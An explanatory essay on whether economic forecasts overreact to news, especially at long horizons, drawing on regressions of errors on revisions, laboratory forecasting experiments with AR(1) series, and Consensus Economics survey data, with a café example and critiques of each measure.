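# Stronger Overreaction to News in Long-Range Forecasts

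## What it means for a forecast to overreact

A forecast overreacts when it moves further on a piece of news than the news justifies, and it underreacts when it does not move far enough. Economists find both faults in the forecasts of banks, stock analysts and ordinary people, and which one they find depends a lot on how far ahead the forecast looks. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, studied average professional forecasts of growth, inflation, consumption and investment in 89 countries. Forecasts for a year ahead or less tended to move too little. Those for two years or more tended to move too much, and the excess was largest at six to ten years, the longest horizon in the data. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, found the same pattern in the laboratory when they had people predict simple computer-generated series.

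Judging whether a forecast reacts too much to news requires a standard. The usual one comes from the rational expectations hypothesis, which holds that people make the statistically best forecast their information allows. Much of macroeconomics assumes this, but economists can also test it. If a forecast already uses everything the forecaster knew, then nothing the forecaster knew can help predict its error. Most research on overreaction looks for exceptions to that rule.

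### A café as an example

Suppose a café serves 1,000 customers in a normal week. At the start of May, the owner has no reason to expect anything unusual, so she forecasts 1,000 for the second week of June. Then a newspaper praises the café, and 1,100 people come in the first week of May. She raises her June forecast to 1,060. In the second week of June, 1,020 people come.

The forecast horizon, h, is how far ahead the forecast period lies. Here it is five weeks, counting from the busy week in May. Her forecast revision is the change in her forecast of the same June week between two dates, here +60. Her forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, 1,020 − 1,060 = −40, so a negative error means her forecast was too high. (Some authors subtract the outcome from the forecast, which reverses the sign.) The rational benchmark is the best forecast she could have made in May with the information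 available to her then. It differs from the outcome of 1,020 because nobody in May could have known about a wet Thursday in June.

The forecaster overreacts only if, over many episodes, her forecasts are on average too high after good news and too low after bad news, so a single error of −40 does not show that she overreacts.

A forecaster can also be wrong on average without overreacting. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) uses the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American panel that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. Between 1981 and 2016, the survey's average forecast of the three-month Treasury rate three quarters ahead was 0.54 percentage points too high, in a period when interest rates mostly fell. This is a persistent bias, whereas overreaction concerns how much forecasts change in response to news,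 so a forecaster who is always half a point too high may still revise by exactly the right amount.

### How fast news should fade

What should the owner have said about June? It depends on how long an unusual crowd lasts. The simplest description of a series that drifts back to normal is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

x(t+1) = μ + ρ · (x(t) − μ) + ε(t+1)

Here x(t) is this week's count and μ is the long-run mean, 1,000 for the café. The persistence ρ is the share of this week's deviation from the mean that remains a week later, and ε is next week's shock, which is unpredictable and averages zero. If ρ is 0.8, a week 100 above the mean is followed, on average, by a week 80 above it.

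Applying the rule twice multiplies the deviation by ρ twice, and applying it h times multiplies it by ρ^h. The shocks that arrive in between average zero, so the best forecast simply leaves them out:

best forecast of x(t+h) = μ + ρ^h · (x(t) − μ)

With ρ = 0.8, the café's best forecast keeps 80 of the extra 100 customers one week ahead, 33 five weeks ahead and 11 ten weeks ahead. The owner should have raised her June forecast to about 1,033. She raised it to 1,060, an increase nearly twice as large as it should have been. A forecast for ten weeks ahead should hardly have changed.

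The share of today's deviation that belongs in the best forecast falls off very differently for different series:

| Persistence ρ | 1 period ahead | 5 periods ahead | 10 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When ρ is 1, the series is a random walk. It has no normal level to return to, and the best forecast at every horizon is today's value, so a large revision to a ten-year forecast is sensible. Judging whether a long-range revision is excessive therefore requires some view of how persistent the series is, which researchers outside the laboratory have to estimate. They also usually cannot see what the forecasters knew. Real series are often more complicated than an AR(1), too. Some keep rising for a while after a shock before they turn, in which case the best forecast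 may move more at a middle horizon than at a short one.

### Over-revision

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, found a way round part of this problem. Researchers may not know what a forecaster had read, but they do know that she knew her own revision. So they can collect many forecasts and fit a straight line, a regression, of errors on revisions:

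outcome − forecast = a + b · revision + remainder

The intercept a captures any constant bias. If forecasts are rational, b is zero, since a forecaster whose upward revisions regularly led to disappointment could have noticed the pattern and made smaller revisions. A negative b means that forecasters revise too much, so outcomes fall below the forecast on average after upward revisions and above it after downward revisions. A positive b means that forecasts move in the right direction but not far enough.

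In the café, busy weeks of 1,100 and slow weeks of 900 are equally common. After a busy week the owner raises her five-week forecast by 60, but the outcome averages only 33 above normal, an error of −27. After a slow week she lowers it by 60, and the error is +27. Plotting error against forecast change gives a line with a slope of −27/60, or about −0.45. A cautious owner who moves her forecast by only 20 each time has errors of +13 after good news and −13 after bad, which gives a slope of about +0.64.

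Afrouzi and colleagues point out that when the earlier forecast is always the same number, as it is here, the slope b gives the degree of overreaction: the forecaster's response is 1/(1 + b) times the right one. For b = −0.45, that is 1.8 times, which matches the ratio of 60 to 33.

They are also fairly critical of the slope as a measure of overreaction. In practice the earlier forecast is not constant, so the size of b depends partly on where the forecast stood before the news. When a series has little persistence and its forecasters are close to rational, they hardly revise their forecasts, and the slope can't be estimated precisely. In simulations, the margin of error became very wide once ρ fell below 0.5. Careless or rounded answers can also produce a negative slope by themselves. Survey researchers still use the test because it needs only the forecasts and the outcomes.

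### Over-extremity

Forecasts are over-extreme when unusually high ones prove too high and unusually low ones too low. Suppose the owner forecasts 1,100 for June whenever she feels confident and 900 whenever she feels gloomy, and the outcomes average 1,050 and 950. Her errors (outcome minus forecast) average −50 and +50 on forecasts that are 100 above and 100 below normal, so the slope of error on forecast is −0.5. The measure depends on the level of the forecast and not its latest change, so it applies even if she has held the 1,100 forecast for months and no news has just arrived.

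Halperin and Mazlish estimate both slopes in a single regression:

error = α + β₁ · revision + β₂ · earlier forecast + remainder

The earlier forecast is the one from the previous survey. A negative β₁ means over-revision and a negative β₂ means over-extremity. The equation includes both the revision and the level of the forecast because the two are correlated. At horizons of two years and more, for instance, a high forecast in one survey tends to come down in the next, so leaving out the level would attribute part of its effect to the revision. Each forecast is also measured against what is usual for that country, variable and horizon, so a high inflation forecast for Switzerland is one that is high by Swiss standards. Without this adjustment, countries with volatile inflation would dominate the estimates.

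The two slopes measure different things, so they can have opposite signs. Suppose that in April the owner hears a rumour that an office will open next door, and she raises her June forecast from 1,000 customers to 1,080, when the rumour justified only 1,060. In May the landlord confirms the opening, which justifies another 30 customers, but she adds only 20. Her forecast is now 1,100, and the best one is 1,090. She underreacted to the confirmation by 10, but her forecast is still 10 too high because she overreacted to the rumour by 20.

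Professional forecasters revise their current-year forecasts too little on average, yet forecasts that were initially high for their country tend to prove too high. In Halperin and Mazlish's pooled data, the slope at that horizon is +0.16 on the revision and −0.06 on the earlier forecast, and both are statistically significant. Kohlhas and Walther (2021), in *Asymmetric Attention*, report a related combination in surveys of households, firms and professionals, who extrapolate from recent events but underreact to new information. Results can also differ because of timing. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, find that forecasts underreact at first to the main shocks behind the business cycle and overshoot later, so a researcher can find either underreaction or overreaction depending on how long after the shock she looks.

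As a result, the literature has no single definition of overreaction, and two papers that seem to contradict each other may be based on different regressions.

### Implied persistence

When forecasters see only the past values of a series and the series is an AR(1), regressing the forecast on the latest value measures overreaction more directly. The slope is the share of today's deviation that the forecaster carries into the future. The correct slope is ρ^h, where ρ is the true persistence of the series and h is the forecast horizon. Implied persistence is the value of ρ that would make the forecasts correct.

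For a forecast one period ahead, the slope equals the implied persistence. If the owner forecasts 1,090 after a week of 1,100, and 910 after a week of 900, the slope is 0.9, while the true ρ is 0.8. Her forecasts for five weeks ahead are 1,060 and 940, which give a slope of 0.60, while the correct slope is 0.33. The fifth root of 0.60 is about 0.90, so her five-week forecasts also match those of someone who believes that 90% of any deviation carries over from each week to the next.

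This number is much easier to interpret than b, and it remains reliable when persistence is low, because the latest value still varies even when rational forecasts barely move. Afrouzi and colleagues used it for that reason, and in their experiment people forecast a series with no persistence as if 0.45 of each deviation would remain. However, it works only where the researcher controls both the series and the information forecasters have. Someone forecasting next year's inflation knows about energy prices, wage deals and elections, so a regression of her forecast on the latest inflation figure would mix her reaction to those things with her reaction to the figure itself.

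### A larger gap or a larger ratio

To say that overreaction is "stronger" at long horizons can mean two things. The absolute gap is the forecaster's response minus the right response. The relative measure is the forecaster's response divided by the right one. Here they are for an owner who believes in a persistence of 0.9 when the truth is 0.8:

| Weeks ahead | Right response | Her response | Gap | Ratio |
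|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 10.5 |

The gap and the ratio both rise until about six weeks. After that, the gap shrinks towards zero, because even someone who exaggerates persistence expects a deviation to die out eventually, while the ratio keeps growing without limit. At twenty weeks her forecast is off by only 11 customers for every 100 in today's deviation, but nearly all of her revision is unjustified. She needs the gap to decide how many staff to hire, and a reader who wants to know how much of her revision to believe needs the ratio. The ratio is undefined for a series with ρ = 0, because the correct response is zero.

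The choice between gap and ratio affects arguments about what causes overreaction. Afrouzi and colleagues reject the idea that people just misjudge ρ, because overreaction would then fade at long horizons, and in their data it does not. That argument applies to the gap, but when overreaction is measured by the ratio, the same mistake makes it grow with the horizon. Misjudging the normal level does leave a lasting gap. If one week of 1,100 convinces the owner that a normal week is now 1,020, all her distant forecasts will be about 20 too high.

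The error-on-revision slope is closer to a measure of the ratio between the actual and warranted revisions than of the gap between them, as the conversion 1/(1 + b) suggests. A slope that grows more negative with the horizon therefore means, roughly, that a larger share of each revision is unwarranted, but not necessarily that the forecast errors are larger.

### Why an average can look sluggish

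Many surveys, including the long-range one that Halperin and Mazlish use, supply only the consensus forecast, the mean of their members' forecasts, and averaging can reverse the sign of the slope. Suppose ten analysts follow one company. Each learns of a different, unrelated event that will raise or lower sales by 1 million, and each overreacts by moving the forecast 2 million. Over many such cases the effects of the other nine events cancel out, so each analyst's revisions are twice as large as they should be and the slope for individuals is −0.5. But if all ten events are good, sales rise by 10 million while the consensus rises by 2 million. The consensus is then 8 million too low, a slope of +4, because each analyst lacks the news that the other nine have. Bordalo and colleagues found this split in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where the slope for forecasts of nominal GDP growth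 over about a year was +0.56 for the consensus and −0.22 for individuals. The effect fades as more of the news becomes public, because the members then react to the same information. A positive consensus slope is therefore weak evidence about how any one person thinks, since it can arise even among perfectly rational people who know different things. A negative consensus slope is harder to explain this way, because differences in information push the slope up.

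## Stronger overreaction when a series is less persistent

Experiments can avoid the problem with survey averages because researchers choose the series, so they know its persistence, and they see every forecast each person makes. Afrouzi and colleagues began a set of such experiments in 2017 and published them in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023. Participants overreacted to the latest value they had seen, and more so when the series was less persistent.

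### The forecasting task

Each participant saw a graph of 40 past values of an AR(1) series with a long-run mean of zero and random shocks with a standard deviation of 20. In each of 40 rounds, the participant forecast the next two values by dragging markers on the screen, and then the computer revealed the next value. The researchers told people only that the numbers came from a "stable random process". They randomly assigned each person a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and showed each person a different series so that the results would not depend on the quirks of a single graph.

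Each forecast earned 100 points minus five for every unit of error, so a miss of 20 or more earned nothing. Under this rule people maximise their expected pay by giving their best forecast. The baseline experiment had 207 participants from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for money. They received $1.80 plus a dollar for every 600 points. A rational forecaster could expect about 2,800 points in total, and the participants averaged 2,004.

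In a further sample from June 2017, 128 online participants forecast one and five periods ahead. In a second, from March 2018, 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science did the baseline task, and the researchers told about half of them what kind of process they were forecasting. In a third, from March 2021, 184 online participants forecast one and ten periods ahead.

### Forecasts one period ahead

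For each level of persistence, the researchers estimated the implied persistence of the one-period forecasts, which should equal the true ρ. The gap and the ratio in this table follow from the values in the May 2021 draft:

| True persistence | Implied persistence | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | undefined |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
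| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.0 |

Suppose the latest value is 20 above the long-run mean. If the persistence ρ is 0.2, the best forecast of the next value is 4 above the mean, but participants' forecasts averaged about 12 above it, 3.1 times the right response. If ρ is 0.8, the best forecast is 16 above the mean and participants' forecasts averaged about 18 above it, 1.1 times the right response. Overreaction therefore shrinks as persistence rises, whether it is measured as the difference between the two forecasts or as their ratio.

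In their *Internet Appendix*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues report the same implied persistence for the four middle series, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.06, so the estimates are fairly precise even though only 28 to 40 people saw each kind of series.

Participants adjusted to each series, but not by enough: their implied persistence rose with the true persistence, but by too little. It would have hardly changed from one row of the table to the next if they had applied the same rule to every series, and would have matched the true values in the first column if they had learned each series well.

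The last row understates participants' errors. When the researchers included earlier values in the regression for the random walk, the weight on the latest value was 1.16 and the weight on the value before it was −0.19. Participants were adding about a sixth of the latest change to the latest value, as if the series had momentum, which a random walk lacks. This mistake barely shows up in a regression on the latest value alone because the level of a random walk varies so widely.

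### Skill, pay and what was on the screen

The benchmark uses the true ρ, which participants had to estimate from the graph. To check whether this made the benchmark unfair, Afrouzi and colleagues simulated a forecaster that estimates the process by regression, using only the values a participant would have seen. The simulated forecaster's implied persistence was about equal to the true one, and its expected score was within 0.3% of that of a forecaster who knew ρ. Forty values are therefore enough to learn such a simple series by regression.

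Training didn't help much either. The MIT students who heard only "stable random process" had an implied persistence of 0.56 when ρ was 0.2 and 0.86 when it was 0.6, close to the values for online participants. The researchers told the other students that the series was an AR(1) with a fixed mean and ρ, but not their values. Those students' implied persistence was 0.65 and 0.88 at the same two values of ρ. If anything, they overreacted more, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

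In a later experiment, 352 people forecast series with ρ below 1 for 40 rounds at a higher rate of pay and 40 at a lower rate. Higher pay had no detectable effect on overreaction or scores.

Two changes to the screen drew attention away from the latest value and had a larger effect. In the baseline condition of the March 2021 experiment, forecasts of the next value were too high by about 22 units for every 100 units by which the latest value exceeded zero. When the researchers drew a red line at zero, the long-run mean, the excess fell to about 8. When they instead made people click on the value from ten periods earlier before forecasting, it fell to about 7.

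Telling people the mean had a smaller effect. In a separate experiment, participants who were told that the long-run mean was zero had an excess of about 22 per 100, compared with 33 for those who were not told. After adjusting for each person's average optimism, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. People who knew the mean still let the latest value pull their forecasts away from it, which is a little hard to explain if overreaction comes only from not knowing the mean.

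In an experiment with 2,434 participants, a different research group (Reimers and Harvey, 2011) also found that people forecast series with low persistence as if they were more persistent than they are.

### The same pattern in surveys

Bordalo and colleagues had already found a similar pattern among professionals when they ran the error-on-revision regression on individual forecasts of 22 macroeconomic and financial series. The slopes were mostly negative, which suggests overreaction, and they were more negative for the less persistent series.

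In *Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues repeated the comparison with one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found the same relationship. They also found that stock analysts underreacted when forecasting sales for most companies, but that the slope was again lower where sales were less persistent. The effect of persistence therefore has the same direction in both surveys, although they differ on whether forecasters overreact on average at this horizon.

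This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the regression is least precise for exactly the series that matter most for the claim. Rational forecasters who predict an AR(1) one period ahead revise by only ρ · ε after a shock of size ε, while their error is the whole of the next shock. The standard error of their slope is therefore roughly

1 / (ρ · √N)

where N is the number of independent forecasts. With 400 forecasts, it is about 0.06 for ρ = 0.8, 0.25 for ρ = 0.2 and 1 for ρ = 0.05. A slope of −0.25 would be strong evidence of overreaction in the first series and no evidence at all in the third. At ρ = 0 rational forecasters never revise, and the slope does not exist.

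Careless answers are a bigger worry than imprecision, which alone would blur the pattern but not create it. Suppose forecasters are rational apart from random slips, typically a fifth as large as the shocks. A slip that makes today's forecast too high raises the revision and lowers the error, which pushes the slope below zero. For ρ = 0.8 the slope is about −0.06, since most of the variation in revisions comes from real news. For ρ = 0.2 it is about −0.33, because most of the variation comes from slips. The slope is therefore much more negative for the less persistent series, even though nobody in this example overreacts.

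Implied persistence, the laboratory measure, has neither problem. It stays precise at low ρ, and errors in the forecasts make the estimate noisier but don't bias it unless they tend to be upward when the latest value is high, which would be overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues could not have used this measure because their professional forecasters knew much more than past values. The experiments are the main reason to believe that the survey pattern is at least partly real.

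Share prices offer some indirect support. Companies with a high ratio of accounting value to market value tend to earn higher returns later, and one common explanation is that investors had overreacted to bad news about them. If so, the effect should be larger for companies whose sales growth is less persistent, and Afrouzi and colleagues found this in American data for 1980 to 2019. Their estimates imply that when the ratio is higher by 1, the yearly return is about 18 percentage points higher if sales growth has no persistence and about 10 points higher if its persistence is 0.5. Extra risk could also explain the higher returns, and the median company had only 18 yearly observations from which to estimate persistence.

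### Low persistence and a long horizon are the same condition

The formula for the best forecast of an AR(1) can be rearranged to show how much weight belongs on the latest value and how much on the long-run mean:

best forecast of x(t+h) = ρ^h · x(t) + (1 − ρ^h) · μ

Persistence ρ and horizon h affect the correct forecast only through ρ^h, the weight it puts on the latest value. That weight is about 11% for a forecast ten periods ahead with ρ = 0.8, two periods ahead with ρ = 0.33, or one period ahead with ρ = 0.11. In all three cases the forecast should be close to the series' average. A forecaster who finds this hard for a fast-fading series next month should also find it hard for a slow-fading series next year.

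If only ρ^h matters, people who forecast the 0.8 series ten periods ahead should respond to the latest value about as strongly as people who forecast a series with a persistence of 0.11 one period ahead. The table has no row for 0.11, but in the rows for 0 and 0.2 people carried 0.45 and 0.62 of the latest value into their forecasts, so the ten-period response should be roughly 0.5. The right response is 0.11. If people only misjudged the persistence, and treated 0.8 as 0.91 at every horizon, the response would be 0.91 to the tenth power, or 0.39.

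To compare horizons, Afrouzi and colleagues took the h-th root of the response at each horizon h, which gives the implied persistence. Participants' implied persistence exceeded the true value by more at longer horizons, whereas a single mistaken belief about ρ would give the same implied persistence at every horizon.

The theory of diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate the probability of outcomes that the latest news has made more likely, underpredicted the overreaction in long-range forecasts. When the researchers fitted the theory to the one-period forecasts, it implied that people react 34% too strongly to each new shock. Even so, its predictions of implied persistence typically differed from the participants' by 0.26 at one period, 0.34 at two and 0.55 at ten. The typical difference at five periods was 0.42, but the experiment covered only the series with ρ from 0.2 to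 0.8 at that horizon.

The paper's own model, in which the latest value distorts people's estimate of the long-run mean, did much better. Persistence and horizon enter it only through ρ^h. Although it was fitted only to the one-period forecasts, its typical error in implied persistence was about 0.03 at five periods and smaller at ten. This is good evidence that ρ^h is the right common measure, but implied persistence is the h-th root of the response, and taking the root makes the fit look better. Someone who carries 0.3 of today's deviation ten periods ahead has an implied persistence of 0.89, and someone who carries 0.5 has 0.93. A model can therefore be off by a fifth or more in the response and still look almost perfect on this scale. For the same reason, a small remaining reaction looks large, since carrying 0.1 of a deviation ten periods ahead gives an implied persistence of 0.79.

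### What the experiments leave out

The task was quite unlike professional forecasting. In the baseline experiment, participants spent about ten seconds on each of 40 rounds, and more than half had never taken a statistics class. The MIT students knew much more mathematics but were also new to the task. A professional who recognised the process could run a regression and avoid almost all of these errors. In their slides for *Overreaction and Working Memory*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues reply that biases also occur where the stakes are high, and that people make many important decisions by judgment rather than by formula. That is a good reason to study the bias, but it doesn't show how large the bias is among experts.

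Pay for accuracy was also a weak incentive at the longest horizon. When ρ = 0.8, outcomes ten periods ahead have a standard deviation of about 33 around even the best forecast, so under the scoring rule someone who always made the best forecast would earn nothing on more than half of these forecasts. People had little reason to think hard about them, and they saw each outcome ten rounds later, which made it hard to learn from mistakes.

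A larger limitation is that the experiments measure how people react to a number when their only context is other numbers. Participants could not read that a factory had closed or that a central bank had changed its target and then judge whether the effect would last, which is most of the work in real long-range forecasting.

The experiment also gave participants little reason to underreact, because they saw each new value immediately and without error. Afrouzi and colleagues acknowledge that noisy information and infrequent updating push forecasts towards underreaction, and that their experiment contains little of either. The experiment can show that overreaction grows as ρ^h falls, but not how far ahead professionals must forecast before overreaction outweighs underreaction.

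A period in the experiment has no fixed length, so ten periods could stand for ten weeks or ten years, depending on how quickly the series fades. If a yearly series has a persistence of 0.99, a forecast ten years ahead should still include about 90% of today's deviation from its mean, and the experiments give little reason to expect much overreaction at that horizon. If the yearly persistence is 0.3, they give reason to expect overreaction at just two years.

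## Economic and interest-rate forecasts from this year to ten years ahead

Professional forecasters know much more than the participants in these experiments did, but nobody knows the true persistence of the series they predict. Finding the horizon at which they start to overreact requires a survey that asks the same people about both this year and the distant future. Halperin and Mazlish analysed such a survey, run by Consensus Economics, a firm that polls banks, consultancies and other forecasters around the world.

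Each survey round covers the current year, each of the next five years, and the average for years six to ten. The April 2025 round, for example, covered growth in each year from 2025 to 2030 and average growth over 2031–2035. The firm ran the survey twice a year until 2013 and has run it quarterly since 2014. Halperin and Mazlish compared the forecasts for GDP growth, inflation, consumption growth and investment growth with World Bank figures, excluding outcomes from 2020 on because of the pandemic.

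### The slopes at each horizon

These are the slopes from their regression of errors on revisions and earlier forecasts, for all countries and variables together, with standard errors in brackets:

| Years ahead | Slope on revision | Slope on earlier forecast | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.02) | 8,513 |
| 1 | 0.04 (0.03) | −0.10 (0.04) | 7,776 |
| 2 | −0.06 (0.03) | −0.13 (0.03) | 7,074 |
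| 3 | −0.06 (0.02) | −0.14 (0.03) | 6,400 |
| 4 | −0.08 (0.01) | −0.17 (0.03) | 5,735 |
| 5 | −0.10 (0.02) | −0.17 (0.03) | 5,067 |
| 6–10 | −0.21 (0.02) | −0.44 (0.04) | 3,221 |

Halperin and Mazlish find that forecasters revise their forecasts too little at horizons of a year or less and too much at two years or more. They also find that forecasts are too extreme at every horizon, and that both the tendency to over-revise and the excess extremity grow with the horizon.

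Under-revision is clear only in forecasts of the current year, because the slope for next year, 0.04, is barely larger than its standard error.

Averaging forecasts hides overreaction by individuals, so the typical forecaster probably starts to overreact at a shorter horizon than the consensus does, perhaps within the first year.

### How large the bias is in percentage points

Halperin and Mazlish measure everything in standard deviations. For each country, variable and horizon, they subtract the average of the forecasts up to that date and divide by the standard deviation of those forecasts. A slope of −0.21 means that when forecasters raise a forecast by one standard deviation, the outcome tends to fall short of the new forecast by 0.21 standard deviations. Their tables don't give the standard deviations needed to convert the bias into percentage points.

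A slope that looks small in these units can go with a large mistake. As an invented example, suppose forecasters typically revise a country's six-to-ten-year growth forecast by 0.1 percentage points between surveys, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. An upward revision of 0.1 points would then go with an average error of about −0.15 points (−0.21 × 0.7). The whole revision would have been unwarranted, even though revisions would explain only about 4% of the variation in errors.

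Bonaglia, d’Arienzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Volatility of Inflation Expectations and Interest Rates*, used the same survey but kept the original units. They looked only at inflation, in 18 advanced economies, with forecasts from 1989 to early 2022. They regressed the forecast error first on the forecast itself and then on the country's average inflation over the previous two years:

| Years ahead | Slope on forecast | Slope on recent inflation |
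|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 1 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| 3 | −1.11 | −0.34 |
| 5 | −1.66 | −0.63 |
| 6–10 | −1.21 | −0.49 |

When the forecast for next year was one point higher than usual for a country, it overshot inflation by 0.36 points more than usual. Two-year forecasts overshot by the full extra point, so inflation was no higher, on average, after a high forecast than after a low one. Five-year forecasts overshot by more than the extra point, so inflation tended to be lower than usual when forecasters had predicted it would be higher.

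Overreaction alone can't easily produce a slope below −1. Someone who exaggerates a genuine signal still moves the forecast in the right direction, so a high forecast should still go with slightly higher inflation. The sample period probably explains some of the result. Bonaglia and colleagues use inflation data up to 2023, which include the surge after the pandemic, while Halperin and Mazlish leave the surge out. Forecasters in the 2010s did not predict it. If their forecasts were also low by past standards, this single large surprise would push the slope down for reasons largely unrelated to how they react to news.

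The slopes on recent inflation seem a better guide to the size of the overreaction, though the surge affects them too. After inflation ran one point above a country's average for two years, two-year-ahead forecasts were about 0.3 points too high and five-year-ahead forecasts about 0.6 points too high. Bonaglia and colleagues estimate that one extra point of expected inflation raises the total real repayments on a ten-year, $100,000 loan by about $6,000, because lenders charge for inflation that doesn't arrive. They base this on the larger slopes in the first column, so the true figure may be well below that.

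Bonaglia and colleagues regressed forecast errors on the past year's revision and the forecast made a year earlier as separate variables, much as Halperin and Mazlish did. The slope on the revision was positive but not statistically significant for the current and next year, but it was −0.85 at two years and −1.30 at five. In both studies, the slope turns negative between one and two years ahead. When Bonaglia and colleagues regressed errors on revisions alone, the slopes at longer horizons were still negative but no longer significant.

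### Are years six to ten comparable?

In Halperin and Mazlish's table, both slopes more than double from the five-year horizon to the six-to-ten-year horizon. But survey respondents forecast a single year for the first horizon and a five-year average for the second.

Averaging over five years can make an existing bias look larger in standard deviations, though it doesn't make rational forecasters look biased, because their errors remain unpredictable. Ups and downs in single years partly cancel in a five-year average, so the errors have a smaller standard deviation, and a bias of the same number of percentage points is larger relative to it. If shocks in different years were unrelated and forecasters always moved their forecasts for all five years together, the standard deviation of the errors would shrink by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The five-year slopes of −0.10 and −0.17 would then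 become −0.22 and −0.38 without any change in behaviour. Halperin and Mazlish report slopes of −0.21 and −0.44.

This calculation probably overstates the effect, since years of weak growth often come in runs and so cancel out less. But the results of Bonaglia and colleagues are consistent with the effect. In percentage points, their slope on the forecast weakens from −1.66 at five years to −1.21 at six to ten years, yet their regression explains 25% of the variation in errors at five years and 55% at six to ten. The longer-range errors are more predictable mainly because they contain less noise.

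Halperin and Mazlish say that their data on forecasts for six to ten years ahead run to 2014 and exclude the pandemic. But forecasts made from 2010 to 2014 for this horizon all extend into 2020 or beyond; one made in 2012, for example, covers 2018 to 2022. Halperin and Mazlish don't explain what they did with these forecasts.

Without the last row of the table, the slope on the revision still falls by 0.22 between the current year and two years ahead, about five times the margin of error. Between two and five years ahead it falls by only 0.04, about the size of the margin of error. The change from underreaction to overreaction is therefore much better established than a steady increase in overreaction afterwards.

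### Countries, variables and periods

The same pattern appears in most subsets of the data. For all four variables, the slope on the revision is positive at short horizons and negative from two years on, and it is most negative at six to ten years. Some of these estimates, such as those for GDP growth two and three years ahead, are not statistically significant. The results hardly change when Halperin and Mazlish remove shocks that hit all countries in the same quarter, or use only the April and October surveys throughout.

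All four findings hold both among the 23 advanced economies and among the 63 emerging ones. Within each group, however, over-extremity clearly grows with the horizon only when the six-to-ten-year forecasts are included, so this part of the fourth finding depends on the least comparable row of the table.

The long-range results also seem to cover fewer countries. The United States appears in 86 surveys, but 31 of the 89 countries appear in 18 or fewer. Those are probably the most recent surveys. If so, these countries add nothing to the long-range results, because their long-range forecasts are for years after 2019.

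The pattern also holds in both the earlier and later halves of the sample. The 2008 financial crisis is a harder test, because a single global recession could make nearly every long-range growth forecast from the preceding decade look too high. Halperin and Mazlish removed every forecast made before 2008 that covered 2008 or later. This cut the six-to-ten-year sample from 3,223 forecasts to 793, and the four findings remained. This is good evidence that the crisis did not create the pattern, although the 793 forecasts come from few survey dates and overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 793 independent forecasts would.

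### Correcting forecasts in advance

A bias that researchers find by looking back may be no use to anyone looking forward. Halperin and Mazlish therefore tested whether past biases could have improved later forecasts. At each survey date, they estimated the two slopes from earlier surveys and then adjusted the new forecast:

corrected forecast = forecast + β₁ · revision + β₂ · earlier forecast

Forecasts are again measured in standard deviations from the norm. Suppose a country's previous six-to-ten-year growth forecast was 1 above its norm and the new one is 1.5 above it. With slopes of −0.21 on the revision and −0.44 on the previous forecast, the rule lowers the new forecast by 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 1, or about 0.55, to about 0.95 above the norm.

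The correction reduced the sum of squared errors by 2.1% for the current year, 11% for the next year, 16–18% for two to five years ahead, and 22.4% for six to ten years ahead.

One reason to be careful with these numbers is timing. In 2005 nobody could compute the error of a forecast made in 2000 for the years 2006 to 2010. Halperin and Mazlish say their rule uses only information a forecaster had at the time, but they describe estimating the slopes on all surveys before the one being corrected and don't mention waiting for outcomes. If they didn't wait, the long-range gains are larger than anyone could have achieved in real time. This matters mainly for forecasts six to ten years ahead, and little for the current year.

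Second, the gains at middle horizons are surprisingly large. If all the quantities had a standard deviation of exactly 1, slopes of −0.10 and −0.17 could remove only about 4% of the squared error at five years, but they removed 16%. The same calculation for six to ten years gives up to 24%, close to the actual 22%. One possible reason for the five-year mismatch is that the standard deviations come from past surveys, so later forecasts can lie far outside their earlier range, which makes the corrections larger.

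At short horizons, the evidence that corrections help is much weaker. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested the best-known forecasting biases on American surveys, mostly on forecasts three quarters ahead. They trained each correction on at least ten years of data, using only outcomes forecasters could already have seen, and then applied it to the next forecast.

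Correcting the average forecast for its revision improved it for only three of twelve economic variables, by less than 5% each, and made it worse for the other nine. The squared error rose by 12% for real GDP growth and by 25% for unemployment. Much of the increase for GDP came in 2020. Forecasters cut their predictions when the pandemic began, and the correction rule, which was based on their usual tendency to revise too little, lowered the predictions further just before the economy rebounded. The rule improved forecasts of consumer price inflation by 1.5%, with nearly all of the gain in 2021 and 2022.

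Halperin and Mazlish's 2.1% gain for the current year is similarly small. Their 11% gain for next year is harder to compare because that test covers a longer horizon and many more countries, uses the earlier forecast as well as the revision, and excludes the pandemic, which spoiled the American results. Eva and Winkler did not test forecasts beyond about a year, so their results do not contradict the long-range finding. But they show that a slope can be statistically significant and still fail to improve the next forecast, which makes the timing problem in the long-range test more important.

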